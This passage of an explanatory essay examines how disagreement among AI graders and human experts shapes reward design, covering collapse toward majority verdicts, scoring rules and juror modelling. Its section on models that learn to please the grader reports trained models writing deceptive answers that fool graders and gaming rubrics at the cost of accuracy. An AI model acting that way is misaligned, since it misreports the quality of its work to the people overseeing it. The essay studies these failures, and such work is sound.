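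Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's own o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 68% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72%, and o3 and Gemini on 77%. Kappa for the three together was 0.42. The pairwise rates imply that the graders were unanimous on about 58% of the responses and split two to one on the rest. The average pairwise rate, 72%, is within the range for the Second Circuit judges deciding whether to impose prison. Zhang and colleagues had looked for difficult requests, so graders would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

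Claude was the strictest of the three, but this explains only part of the disagreement. It flagged 12.6 percentage points more responses than o3, yet the two disagreed on 32.5% of responses, so o3 must have flagged some that Claude passed, about 10% of the total. As with the asylum judges, the gap between the graders' overall rates understates how often they disagree.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The specification requires factual accuracy, but the graders differed over whether a deliberate omission violates it. The grader o3 found the response compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude found the curriculum inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather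 than to oversight.

### Two graders and a filter

The choice of grader also affects what a model learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different graders. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the grader. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight graders judge whether a source supports a claim. Graders with similar average accuracy differed in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones, and training would reinforce the chosen grader's tendency.

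Liu and colleagues therefore combined two graders. Each rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers read off the probability that the grader gives to each rating. From these probabilities they calculate the grader's expected rating E and its variance, and use the variance to measure confidence c:

c = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (c₁ + c₂) / 5

Suppose the first grader assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, so E is 4, the variance is 0 and c is 1. The second splits its probability equally between 2 and 4, so E is 3, the variance is 1 and c is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, and the reward is 0.73. A plain average would have given a reward of 0.70.

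If the graders' scores for an answer are too far apart, the model learns nothing from that answer. For the medical questions, the limit was a gap of 1.2 points. The researchers replace the reward of a disputed answer with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
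| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Combining the two graders helped only when the filter removed the answers on which they disagreed most. Another pair, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.307 with plain averaging, between their separate scores of 0.296 and 0.338. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised the pair's score to 0.347. On the science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single grader 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

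The medical gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. In a smaller test, the model scored 0.314 without a filter, 0.330 when the filter dropped 5% of answers and 0.273 when it dropped 2%. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training graders as well as the test grader, but the rankings were similar when a model from another family regraded the answers.

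The method treats disagreement as a sign that the reward is unreliable. This makes sense if the graders are measuring the same thing and one has made a mistake. If they disagree because the standard permits two readings, the method filters out the cases from which the model could have learned this. Liu and colleagues warn that it could also discard an answer in which only one grader has detected a danger.

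### Agreement among graders and agreement among experts

Suppose half of all psychiatrists think a chatbot must remind a distressed user that it is an AI, and half think the reminder does harm. Three AI graders that learned from similar text might all require the reminder. The graders would then agree 100% of the time, while two psychiatrists drawn at random would agree 50% of the time. A developer who looked only at the graders would conclude that the question was settled.

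Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared AI graders with a large number of people. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled. Kohli counted a grader as wrong if it differed from the human majority, and used the average correlation r between the graders' errors to estimate how many independent opinions the panel of k graders was worth:

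effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent graders of the same accuracy. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tasks.

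Across questions, disagreement among the panel's graders also correlated only weakly (0.30) with disagreement among the 100 people, so a developer can't substitute a panel's split for the label distribution. The people in this study weren't experts and the task wasn't normative, so the numbers may differ for law or psychiatry. But there is no obvious reason to expect the graders' errors to be more independent in those fields.

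More accurate graders can still make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Ten graders, made by giving five weaker open models two different prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent graders. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Similar training data and methods are plausible causes, though Hossain and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify which matters.

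High correlation with human scores can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, an AI grader's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with one another. However, the grader overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which raised the correlation by exaggerating the differences between them. It also failed to capture the range of human opinion.

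Even making one grader more consistent can reduce its agreement with experts. *RAR^2* (2026) had a grader apply the same criterion to the same answer several times and found that unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Making the grader always choose its most probable next word made its verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%. The paper's method instead drops a criterion if its verdicts on the same answer vary too much compared with how much they differ between answers. This method raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%.

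### Models that learn to please the grader

A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in testing because the model can learn to exploit them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model trained against one AI grader learned to write deceptive answers that also earned high scores from stronger graders not used in its training. High scores from a second AI grader are therefore weak evidence that a trained model has improved.

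A strong grader can't make up for gaps in the rubric either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a strong grader. AI graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise. If experts had disagreed about what the rubric should include, the model would have learned to satisfy whichever expert wrote it.

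### The case for writing the standard down

Written standards still have advantages over a collection of verdicts. Anyone can read OpenAI's specification and object to a passage, whereas a record of judges' eighteen-month prison sentences doesn't show what the judges thought punishment was for. Separate scores for each criterion show why an answer lost points. A developer who decides that a principle is wrong can change the text and regrade the answers without asking hundreds of experts for new verdicts.

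Disagreement between models can also help drafters find problems in a specification. Zhang and colleagues compared requests that five OpenAI models handled alike with requests they handled very differently. All five broke the specification on 0.7% of the first group and 9.7% of the second. Some requests in the second group exposed a conflict in the text, such as between assuming that users mean well and withholding information that could be dangerous. OpenAI could resolve such a conflict by stating which principle takes priority, and critics could then dispute that decision.

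The public can also help write the standard. In an exercise that He and colleagues describe, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for Anthropic's models. Some proposals contradicted each other, so the developers still had to decide which to keep.

But publishing the text doesn't reveal how a grader interprets it. Courts publish their reasons, follow precedents and hear appeals, but AI training has no comparable safeguards, as He and colleagues point out. Buyl and colleagues add that a questionable interpretation can spread across millions of conversations at once, while legal precedents develop case by case. Developers could publish their graders' verdicts on disputed cases and have several experts independently judge a sample of those cases. This would show how often experts share the graders' interpretation, and which passages experts interpret differently from one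 another.

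## What single-answer rewards teach a model about disputed cases

Suppose 60% of judges would grant an asylum claim and 40% would refuse it. A developer draws one judge at random and gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches that judge's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. If the model answers "grant" with probability q, then:

expected reward = 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

When 60% of judges would grant a claim, a model that answers "grant" 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while a model that always answers "grant" earns 0.60. The expected reward rises with the probability of answering "grant", so the model does best if it never gives the answer that two judges in five would give. If only 51% of judges would grant the claim, the reward rises more slowly, but always answering "grant" still earns the most.

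### How certainty builds up in training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) moves the model in the same direction. If two of its eight answers to the file are grants, each grant has an advantage of +1.73 when the judge grants the claim and −1.73 when the judge refuses it, which averages +0.35 over many judges. If six of the eight answers are already grants, each refusal has an average advantage of −0.35. Training therefore pushes the share of grants past 60%, and the push stops only when all eight answers are the same.

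With a majority-vote label, each of the two grants receives +1.73 every time, whether the judges split 60–40 or 99–1. If a randomly drawn judge supplied the label each time, the average would be +0.35 for the 60–40 split and +1.70 for the 99–1 split, so the strength of the consensus would at least affect how quickly the model becomes certain.

Rewarding the model for matching the recorded verdict pushes its probability of "grant" from 60% to certainty. Having only one verdict per case wouldn't do this by itself. A developer could instead train the model to imitate the record by maximizing the probability it gives the recorded verdicts. Over many claims like this one, the best probability for "grant" would then be 60%.

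Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the underlying cause of this is maximizing expected reward, not too little exploration. In one of their tests, a program trained with GRPO to move through a grid with four equally rewarding regions ended up going mostly to one of them, even with an added incentive to explore. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already described a similar "preference collapse" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports a practical symptom in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where models often become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts.

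### A penalty for changing too much

Developers often subtract a penalty when training moves the model far from its original behavior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use a known formula for the best the model can do under such a penalty, where β is the penalty's strength:

final probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(expected reward / β)

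The table shows how often, according to the formula, a model would answer "grant" after training if it started out equally likely to grant or refuse a claim.

| Reward | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a random judge, 60% would grant | 60% | 88% |
| Match with a random judge, 80% would grant | 77% | 99.8% |
| Match with a random judge, 99% would grant | 88% | Over 99.9% |
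| Match with the majority, any split | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The strong penalty happens to reproduce the 60–40 split, but it leaves too much probability on the minority verdict in the 99–1 case. No single value of β reproduces every split, and the exact figures would differ under GRPO because it rescales the rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a penalty prevents complete collapse, since every answer keeps some probability, but that probability can be negligible. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low value, the minority verdict in a 60–40 case has practically no chance of appearing.

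If judges split evenly, both verdicts have the same expected reward, so training doesn't change how often the model gives each one. A model that refused 70% of such claims before training would still refuse 70%, even though the judges don't favor refusal.

### The agreement ceiling

On each case, the answer most likely to match a randomly drawn expert is the most common verdict, so:

agreement ceiling = average, over all cases, of the share of experts who give the most common verdict

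Suppose that, out of 100 claims, judges would split 99–1 on 50, 80–20 on 30 and 60–40 on 20. The ceiling is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 85.5%. Neither a larger model nor more training can raise it. A model can score higher only if it has information about which judge will decide, such as the name of the courthouse in the file. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect that the model has learned to recognize judges.

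Researchers often know the agreement rate but not the split on each case. With two possible verdicts and a large pool of experts, an agreement rate A still puts limits on the ceiling:

A ≤ agreement ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals A if experts are unanimous on some cases and evenly split on the rest, and it reaches the upper limit if every case divides them in the same proportion. In the Texas bail study, different magistrates reached the same result in similar cases about 55% of the time. The ceiling is therefore between 55% and about 66% for a model that knows only the recorded facts and not which magistrate decided the case.

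If 1,000 claims each split judges 60–40 in favor of granting, and each has only one recorded verdict, about 400 will be recorded as refusals, and nothing in the files will distinguish them from the other 600. A model that memorized every verdict would match all the training labels but would match a second judge only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always granted would match the second judge 60% of the time. On these claims, any gain in training accuracy above 60% lowers the model's expected agreement with other judges.

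Adding judges helps slowly. A majority of three judges would still refuse 35% of these claims, and a majority of five would refuse 32%. More votes make it easier to tell which side is larger, but they don't make the case less disputed. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which the share of dissent on an item usually stayed about the same however many people labeled it.

### Reasoning models and divided raters

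In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (June 2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested whether existing models trained with RLVR were worse than RLHF counterparts at predicting how people would disagree. They compared pairs of models at five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest pair was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

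Raters in the five datasets labeled hate speech, chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, or judged whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. At least four people had rated each item. A model read the raters' instructions and estimated what share of the raters had given a particular label, such as "hate speech". For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 random items and 200 items on which between a third and a half of the raters had dissented.

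Two measures compare the predictions with the raters' actual choices. Variance correlation is the correlation between the predicted and actual variances, and it shows whether a model can tell which items people dispute. If a share p of raters choose a label, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is highest at an even split. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. If the true shares for two items are 40% and 50%, and a model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect but the average gap is 30 percentage points.

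The RLVR models had the smaller gap in only 18% of 50 comparisons on the high-disagreement items. Asking the RLHF models to reason step by step before answering improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the RLVR models' poor results. The table shows the average gap in percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| High-disagreement items | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, step by step | RLVR |
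|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The RLVR models did worse than the step-by-step RLHF models on all five datasets, but better than the RLHF models that answered directly on four of them. With worked examples in the prompt, the RLVR models did worse than the RLHF models that answered directly on four datasets. The main result therefore depends partly on how the RLHF models answered. On the random items, the RLVR models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons, a statistically significant advantage, but neither group was clearly better on variance correlation.

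None of these models did well. The true split on every high-disagreement item was between one-third and two-thirds, so always guessing 50% would have produced an error of less than 17 points, smaller than any average in the table. A small gap on these items therefore doesn't show that a model can recognize disagreement. A small model that Ni and colleagues trained directly on human splits had a gap of only 9.4 points on the disputed chatbot answers, but its variance correlation on random items for the same task was almost zero. It seems to have learned to guess near the middle without learning which answers people dispute.

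Forcing the RLVR models to reason for longer rarely helped. The researchers also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the RLVR model focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one answer, encourages the RLVR model's approach.

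The experiment can't establish that cause, because it compares finished models that differ in other ways. The four smaller "RLVR" models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, not through RLVR. The smallest "RLHF" model belongs to the Tulu family, whose developers used RLVR. Most of the raters were not experts, and the researchers did not train any of the RLVR or RLHF models on the raters' disputed labels. To test the 60–40 derivation directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same cases, giving some copies single verdicts and others the full split, and then compare their predictions.

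### Later and contrary results

Other researchers have found smaller or opposite effects of reasoning. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant a prediction no better than assuming that every option was equally popular. DeepSeek-R1, the RLVR model, scored 34.5, slightly higher than the 32.9 scored by a version of DeepSeek-V3. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

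Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76–24. A 60–40 case therefore falls in the range where tuning made predictions worse.

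*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that seven reasoning models assigned to each answer before and after reasoning. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is better, and 100 people had judged each item. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the model's probabilities were closer to the human split after reasoning. When the researchers gave one model's written reasoning to another, the text almost entirely determined which answer was most probable. It had much less influence on how closely the full set of probabilities matched the human split, which depended mostly on the model that received it.

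This result conflicts less with Ni and colleagues' than it appears to, because Chen and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning within a model, whereas Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. Together, the studies support the claim that training toward one good answer helps most where people agree and can do harm where they don't. It is still unclear whether RLVR is worse than RLHF in this respect, and all of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

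A more recent study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), put questions about court opinions and dissents to models and human annotators, and let the models answer that it was hard to say. The less the annotators agreed, the less certain the models were. In most mismatches, a model declined to take a side when a person had taken one. Current models can therefore retain some sense of what is contested, at least when the answer format lets them express it, but a reward for matching a court's verdict gives no credit for answering that it is hard to say.

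### What a single answer leaves out

Rewarding only the majority's answer most obviously loses minority views. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the group a hateful remark targets may be a small share of its raters, so a majority vote can overrule the people best placed to recognize the insult. The same could happen among experts. If two of ten asylum adjudicators know the applicant's country and recognize a threat that the other eight miss, the majority label is a refusal, and training on it makes the model less likely to give the better-informed answer.

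Rewarding a single answer can also make a model overconfident in a way that the usual calibration tests miss. These tests check whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues note that if the answer key is a majority vote, a model that is 100% sure of the majority's verdict counts as perfectly calibrated even when 40% of raters dissent.

Users lose the warning that a case is disputed, which is a separate problem from overconfidence. A chatbot could be right to be almost certain that most psychiatrists would break a patient's confidence in some situation, but its user would still want to know that two in five would not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement in the human preference data they examined had identifiable causes, such as vague requests or differing tastes in style, but standard reward models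 and AI graders failed to account for this disagreement. In law, the warning matters most on the least settled questions. According to *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), the judges of the European Court of Human Rights often disagree in the "key cases" the court selects each year, many of which raise new legal issues.

### Test scores that ignore dissent

The fourth problem is inflated test scores. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100% against majority labels, even if 40% of experts reject each of its answers. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, before chatbots were widespread, on tasks such as detecting toxic comments.

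To avoid counting a rater's slip as a dissenting opinion, the study used comments that the same person had rated twice. If raters contradict themselves at rate r, and each rating departs from the person's usual view with probability f, then r = 2f(1 − f). On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 29%, so f was about 18%. Correcting for this turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

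Gordon and colleagues' paper is best known for reporting that performance on toxic comments falls from 0.95 to 0.73. These figures are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The 0.95 is the best published model's score, but the 0.73 is the ceiling for a perfect predictor of the majority's label. The reported drop is still a fair summary, because one real model's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726 when they tested it both ways. The ceiling depends on how raters' slips are estimated, and a second method put it at 0.81.

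The table gives the ceilings for four other tasks, measured as accuracy.

| Task | Every rating counted | After removing raters' slips |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Using a majority label does little harm when people are identifying a cat in a photograph, but much more when they are judging whether an article is credible, which is closer to what judges and psychiatrists do. The correction to measured accuracy is only partial. On toxic comments that some people had rated at least three times, it moved accuracy about a quarter of the way toward the value based on each person's most frequent answer.

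Learning with Disagreements is a series of public competitions first held in 2021. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third, where systems had to predict human disagreement. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that used a technique that works well in mathematics. A model makes ten attempts, an AI grader checks each step of the reasoning, and the attempt with the best-rated reasoning is used. For predicting human disagreement, this was hardly better than taking one attempt. Averaging the ten predictions worked better on every dataset. The best of the ten attempts was often far more accurate than the average, but checking the reasoning didn't identify it.

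### The case for one answer

A court must grant a claim or refuse it. Gordon and colleagues make the same point about online platforms, which must remove a comment or leave it up, so even a model that perfectly predicts how people will split can make decisions that many of them reject. Randomizing decisions to match the split would be worse than choosing one side. If 60% of judges would grant a claim, a model that granted identical claims at random 60% of the time would treat two identical applicants differently 48% of the time. It would also agree with fewer judges, on average, than a model that always granted the claim.

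A fixed answer treats like cases alike, as critics of the sentencing "lottery" wanted, but it does so by sharply separating cases that judges see as only slightly different. If 51% of judges would grant one claim and 49% would grant another, a model trained on majority labels learns to always grant the first and refuse the second. The second applicant then loses every time, instead of having a nearly even chance with a randomly assigned judge.

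Combining verdicts also removes real mistakes. Correcting for raters' slips raised the ceiling for article credibility by more than 13 points, which suggests that much of that disagreement was error. The credibility dataset had no repeated ratings, so Gordon and colleagues had to infer the slips from patterns among raters. For adult content, where many people had rated the same page twice, the ceiling hardly changed. Developers can't assume that most disagreement is error without asking some experts the same question again.

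Cost is a more practical argument for single verdicts. A developer who can pay for 1,000 expert verdicts could label 1,000 cases once or 200 cases five times, and the model may well learn more about the law from the larger set. But measuring the ceiling takes far less data than training. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a pilot of about 1,000 examples is enough for a reliable estimate, though too few to train a good classifier. A developer could therefore collect single verdicts on most cases and several on a random sample.

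The need for a decision also doesn't determine when to discard information about the disagreement. A developer who knows that judges split 60–40 can still choose the majority's verdict at the end, send the case to a second reviewer, or tell the applicant's lawyer that an appeal is worth considering, but the split can't be recovered from the verdict "grant" alone.

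## Reward functions that keep the disagreement

A developer can preserve disagreement between experts by asking the model for a probability instead of a verdict. For example, the model reads an asylum file and estimates how likely a judge is to grant the claim, and its reward depends on how close the estimate is to a judge's actual decision. The probability leaves out who holds which view and why. Other designs keep some of that information, but they need more data and more decisions from the developer.

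### Scoring a stated probability

The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. With a grant recorded as 1 and a refusal as 0, it is:

reward = −(verdict − stated probability)²

If 60% of judges would grant the claim and the model states a probability of q, then:

expected reward = −0.6 × (1 − q)² − 0.4 × q² = −0.24 − (q − 0.6)²

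The last term is zero only when q is 0.6. Stating 0.6 earns −0.24 on average, compared with −0.25 for stating 0.5 and −0.40 for stating 1. The developer doesn't need to know the split in advance. One verdict per file is enough if the judge is chosen at random.

Some systems need an answer as well as a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two in one reward, where "correct" is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't:

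reward = correct − (correct − stated confidence)²

In the 60–40 case, answering "grant" with 60% confidence earns 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and answering "refuse" with 40% confidence earns 0.16. Damani and colleagues prove that the most probable answer, stated with honest confidence, always earns the most. Without the first term, a model could answer with nonsense, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has this problem even with the first term, because its penalties have no upper limit. "Grant" with 60% confidence would earn −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for nonsense with zero confidence.

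However, the reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. A model that is right with probability q, and reports that probability honestly, receives an average reward of q², so improving from 0% to 10% accuracy adds only 0.01. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the confidence term.

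Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. The new reward reduced this gap to 3 points, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward). On six other sets of questions, it reduced the gap from 46 points to 21. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to think about its uncertainty reduced the gap only from 37 points to 34.

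These questions each have one right answer, so the model was learning to report its own uncertainty. A model's forecast can be the same whether it lacks information or the judges disagree. Suppose a model can't tell ten files apart, and every judge would grant the same six and refuse the other four. Its best forecast that a judge will grant any given file is 60%, even though the judges agree on every file. If the judges instead split 60–40 on every file, the best forecast is also 60%. A developer with two verdicts per file could also ask the model for the probability that the two judges agree, which is 100% in the first case and 52% in the second.

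GRPO can also make a proper scoring rule favor the wrong forecast, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 60% of judges would grant a claim, the model gives two forecasts, 0.60 and 0.70, and the developer has one judge's verdict. If the judge granted the claim, 0.70 is closer and receives an advantage of +1. If the judge refused, it receives −1. Over many judges, 0.70 averages +0.20, so training pushes the forecast past 0.60 and toward certainty. The Brier score discourages this by making the loss after a refusal larger than the gain after a grant, but the division makes the two equal. Without the division, 0.70 would receive +0.035 after a grant and −0.065 after a refusal, for an average of −0.005, which correctly favors 0.60.

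Scoring both forecasts against ten verdicts on the same file also solves the problem, because 0.60 then earns more than 0.70 whenever the judges split six to four. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes a similar case for using several verdicts in ordinary supervised training, because they estimate the split far better than one does. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem with a modified version of GRPO, which produced well-calibrated forecasts.

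### Modeling each expert

A 60–40 split can arise in different ways. In one imaginary court, every judge wavers and grants a certain kind of claim 60% of the time. In another, 60% of the judges always grant such claims and the rest always refuse them.

| | Every judge wavers | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that grant the claim | 60% | 60% |
| Two different judges agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same judge agrees with an earlier verdict | 52% | 100% |

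Without the judges' identities, a data set looks the same for both courts, and a model trained on the Brier score would forecast 60% in both. But averaging the verdicts is harmless only in the first court. To tell the courts apart, a developer has to know which judge gave each verdict and see the same judge decide either the same claim twice or several similar claims.

Real raters fall somewhere in between. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. It cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

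In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts each rater's verdict separately and lets the developer choose whose verdicts count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model learns from the comment's text, the rater's past ratings and self-reported details such as the rater's age, race and politics. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws a jury that fits the description and averages its members' predicted ratings of a new comment, then reports the median of these averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

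The predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. The gap was widest for Black raters, whose ratings the standard model missed by 1.12 points and the new one by 0.65. A version given only the raters' demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. A developer who picks psychiatrists for an expert panel by age, sex or training may therefore not capture the outlooks that divide them.

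When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, the moderators' choices changed 14% of the system's classifications. A developer could use a jury's predicted average as a reward. For example, psychiatrist A gave many chatbot answers a 4 for boundaries where psychiatrist C gave them a 2. A panel with two seats for A's outlook and one for C's would give such an answer 3.33, and reversing the seats would give it 2.67. The reward would still be an average, but anyone could see how the developer weighted the two outlooks and argue for a different balance.

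Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, replaces the average with a vote. The system first learns a few reward functions shared by the whole population, and describes each juror by the weight they give each function. Each juror's reward model then ranks the candidate replies, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman tested this with invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Four voting rules chose the same reply in seven of nine votes by juries from a single century, but in only one of three votes by juries that mixed the centuries, so the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome when jurors are divided. The system picks among finished replies, and Freedman didn't use the votes to train a language model.

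Freedman also proposes dropping older jurors as society's values change. If the jurors were US immigration judges, this would soon replace the judges of 2024 with the bench the government has since assembled.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses individual raters' views in reinforcement learning to teach AI agents how to handle private information. An AI grader reads each annotator's comments on a task in a separate block, then compares two new answers to that task. It is instructed that annotators may disagree or make mistakes, and that it should use its own judgment. The comments influence the reward without being averaged or reduced to a majority vote, but the grader decides how much each one counts, and a developer can't adjust that weighting as easily as the seats on a jury.

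### The vote inside an ordinary reward model

A developer who pools comparisons from many experts has chosen a voting rule, usually without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that an ordinary reward model ranks options by their Borda count if the raters differ in ways the model's input doesn't record. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

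Suppose psychiatrists compare three replies to a distressed user. The first immediately refers the user to a crisis line, the second asks about suicidal thoughts and then refers, and the third only asks. Sixty percent of the psychiatrists rank them in that order. The other 40 percent rank asking and then referring first, asking alone second and immediate referral last.

| Reply | Preferred to "refer at once" | Preferred to "ask, then refer" | Preferred to "only ask" | Borda count |
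|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer at once | | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Ask, then refer | 40% | | 100% | 0.70 |
| Only ask | 40% | 0% | | 0.20 |

The reward model gives its highest score to "ask, then refer", although most psychiatrists rank first "refer at once", which therefore beats every other reply head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count.

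"Ask, then refer" is a defensible winner, since every psychiatrist ranks it first or second. But it wins only because the data include "only ask", which nobody ranks first. Without that reply, "refer at once" would have won 60–40. The majority could also make "refer at once" win by dishonestly ranking "ask, then refer" last, which would lower the latter's Borda count to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. The incentive is probably stronger for experts who know how a developer will use their grades and care about the result.

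Comparisons also don't show how strongly anyone feels. In one of the study's examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many it has.

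Their alternative is a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model fits these so that:

probability that A is preferred to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

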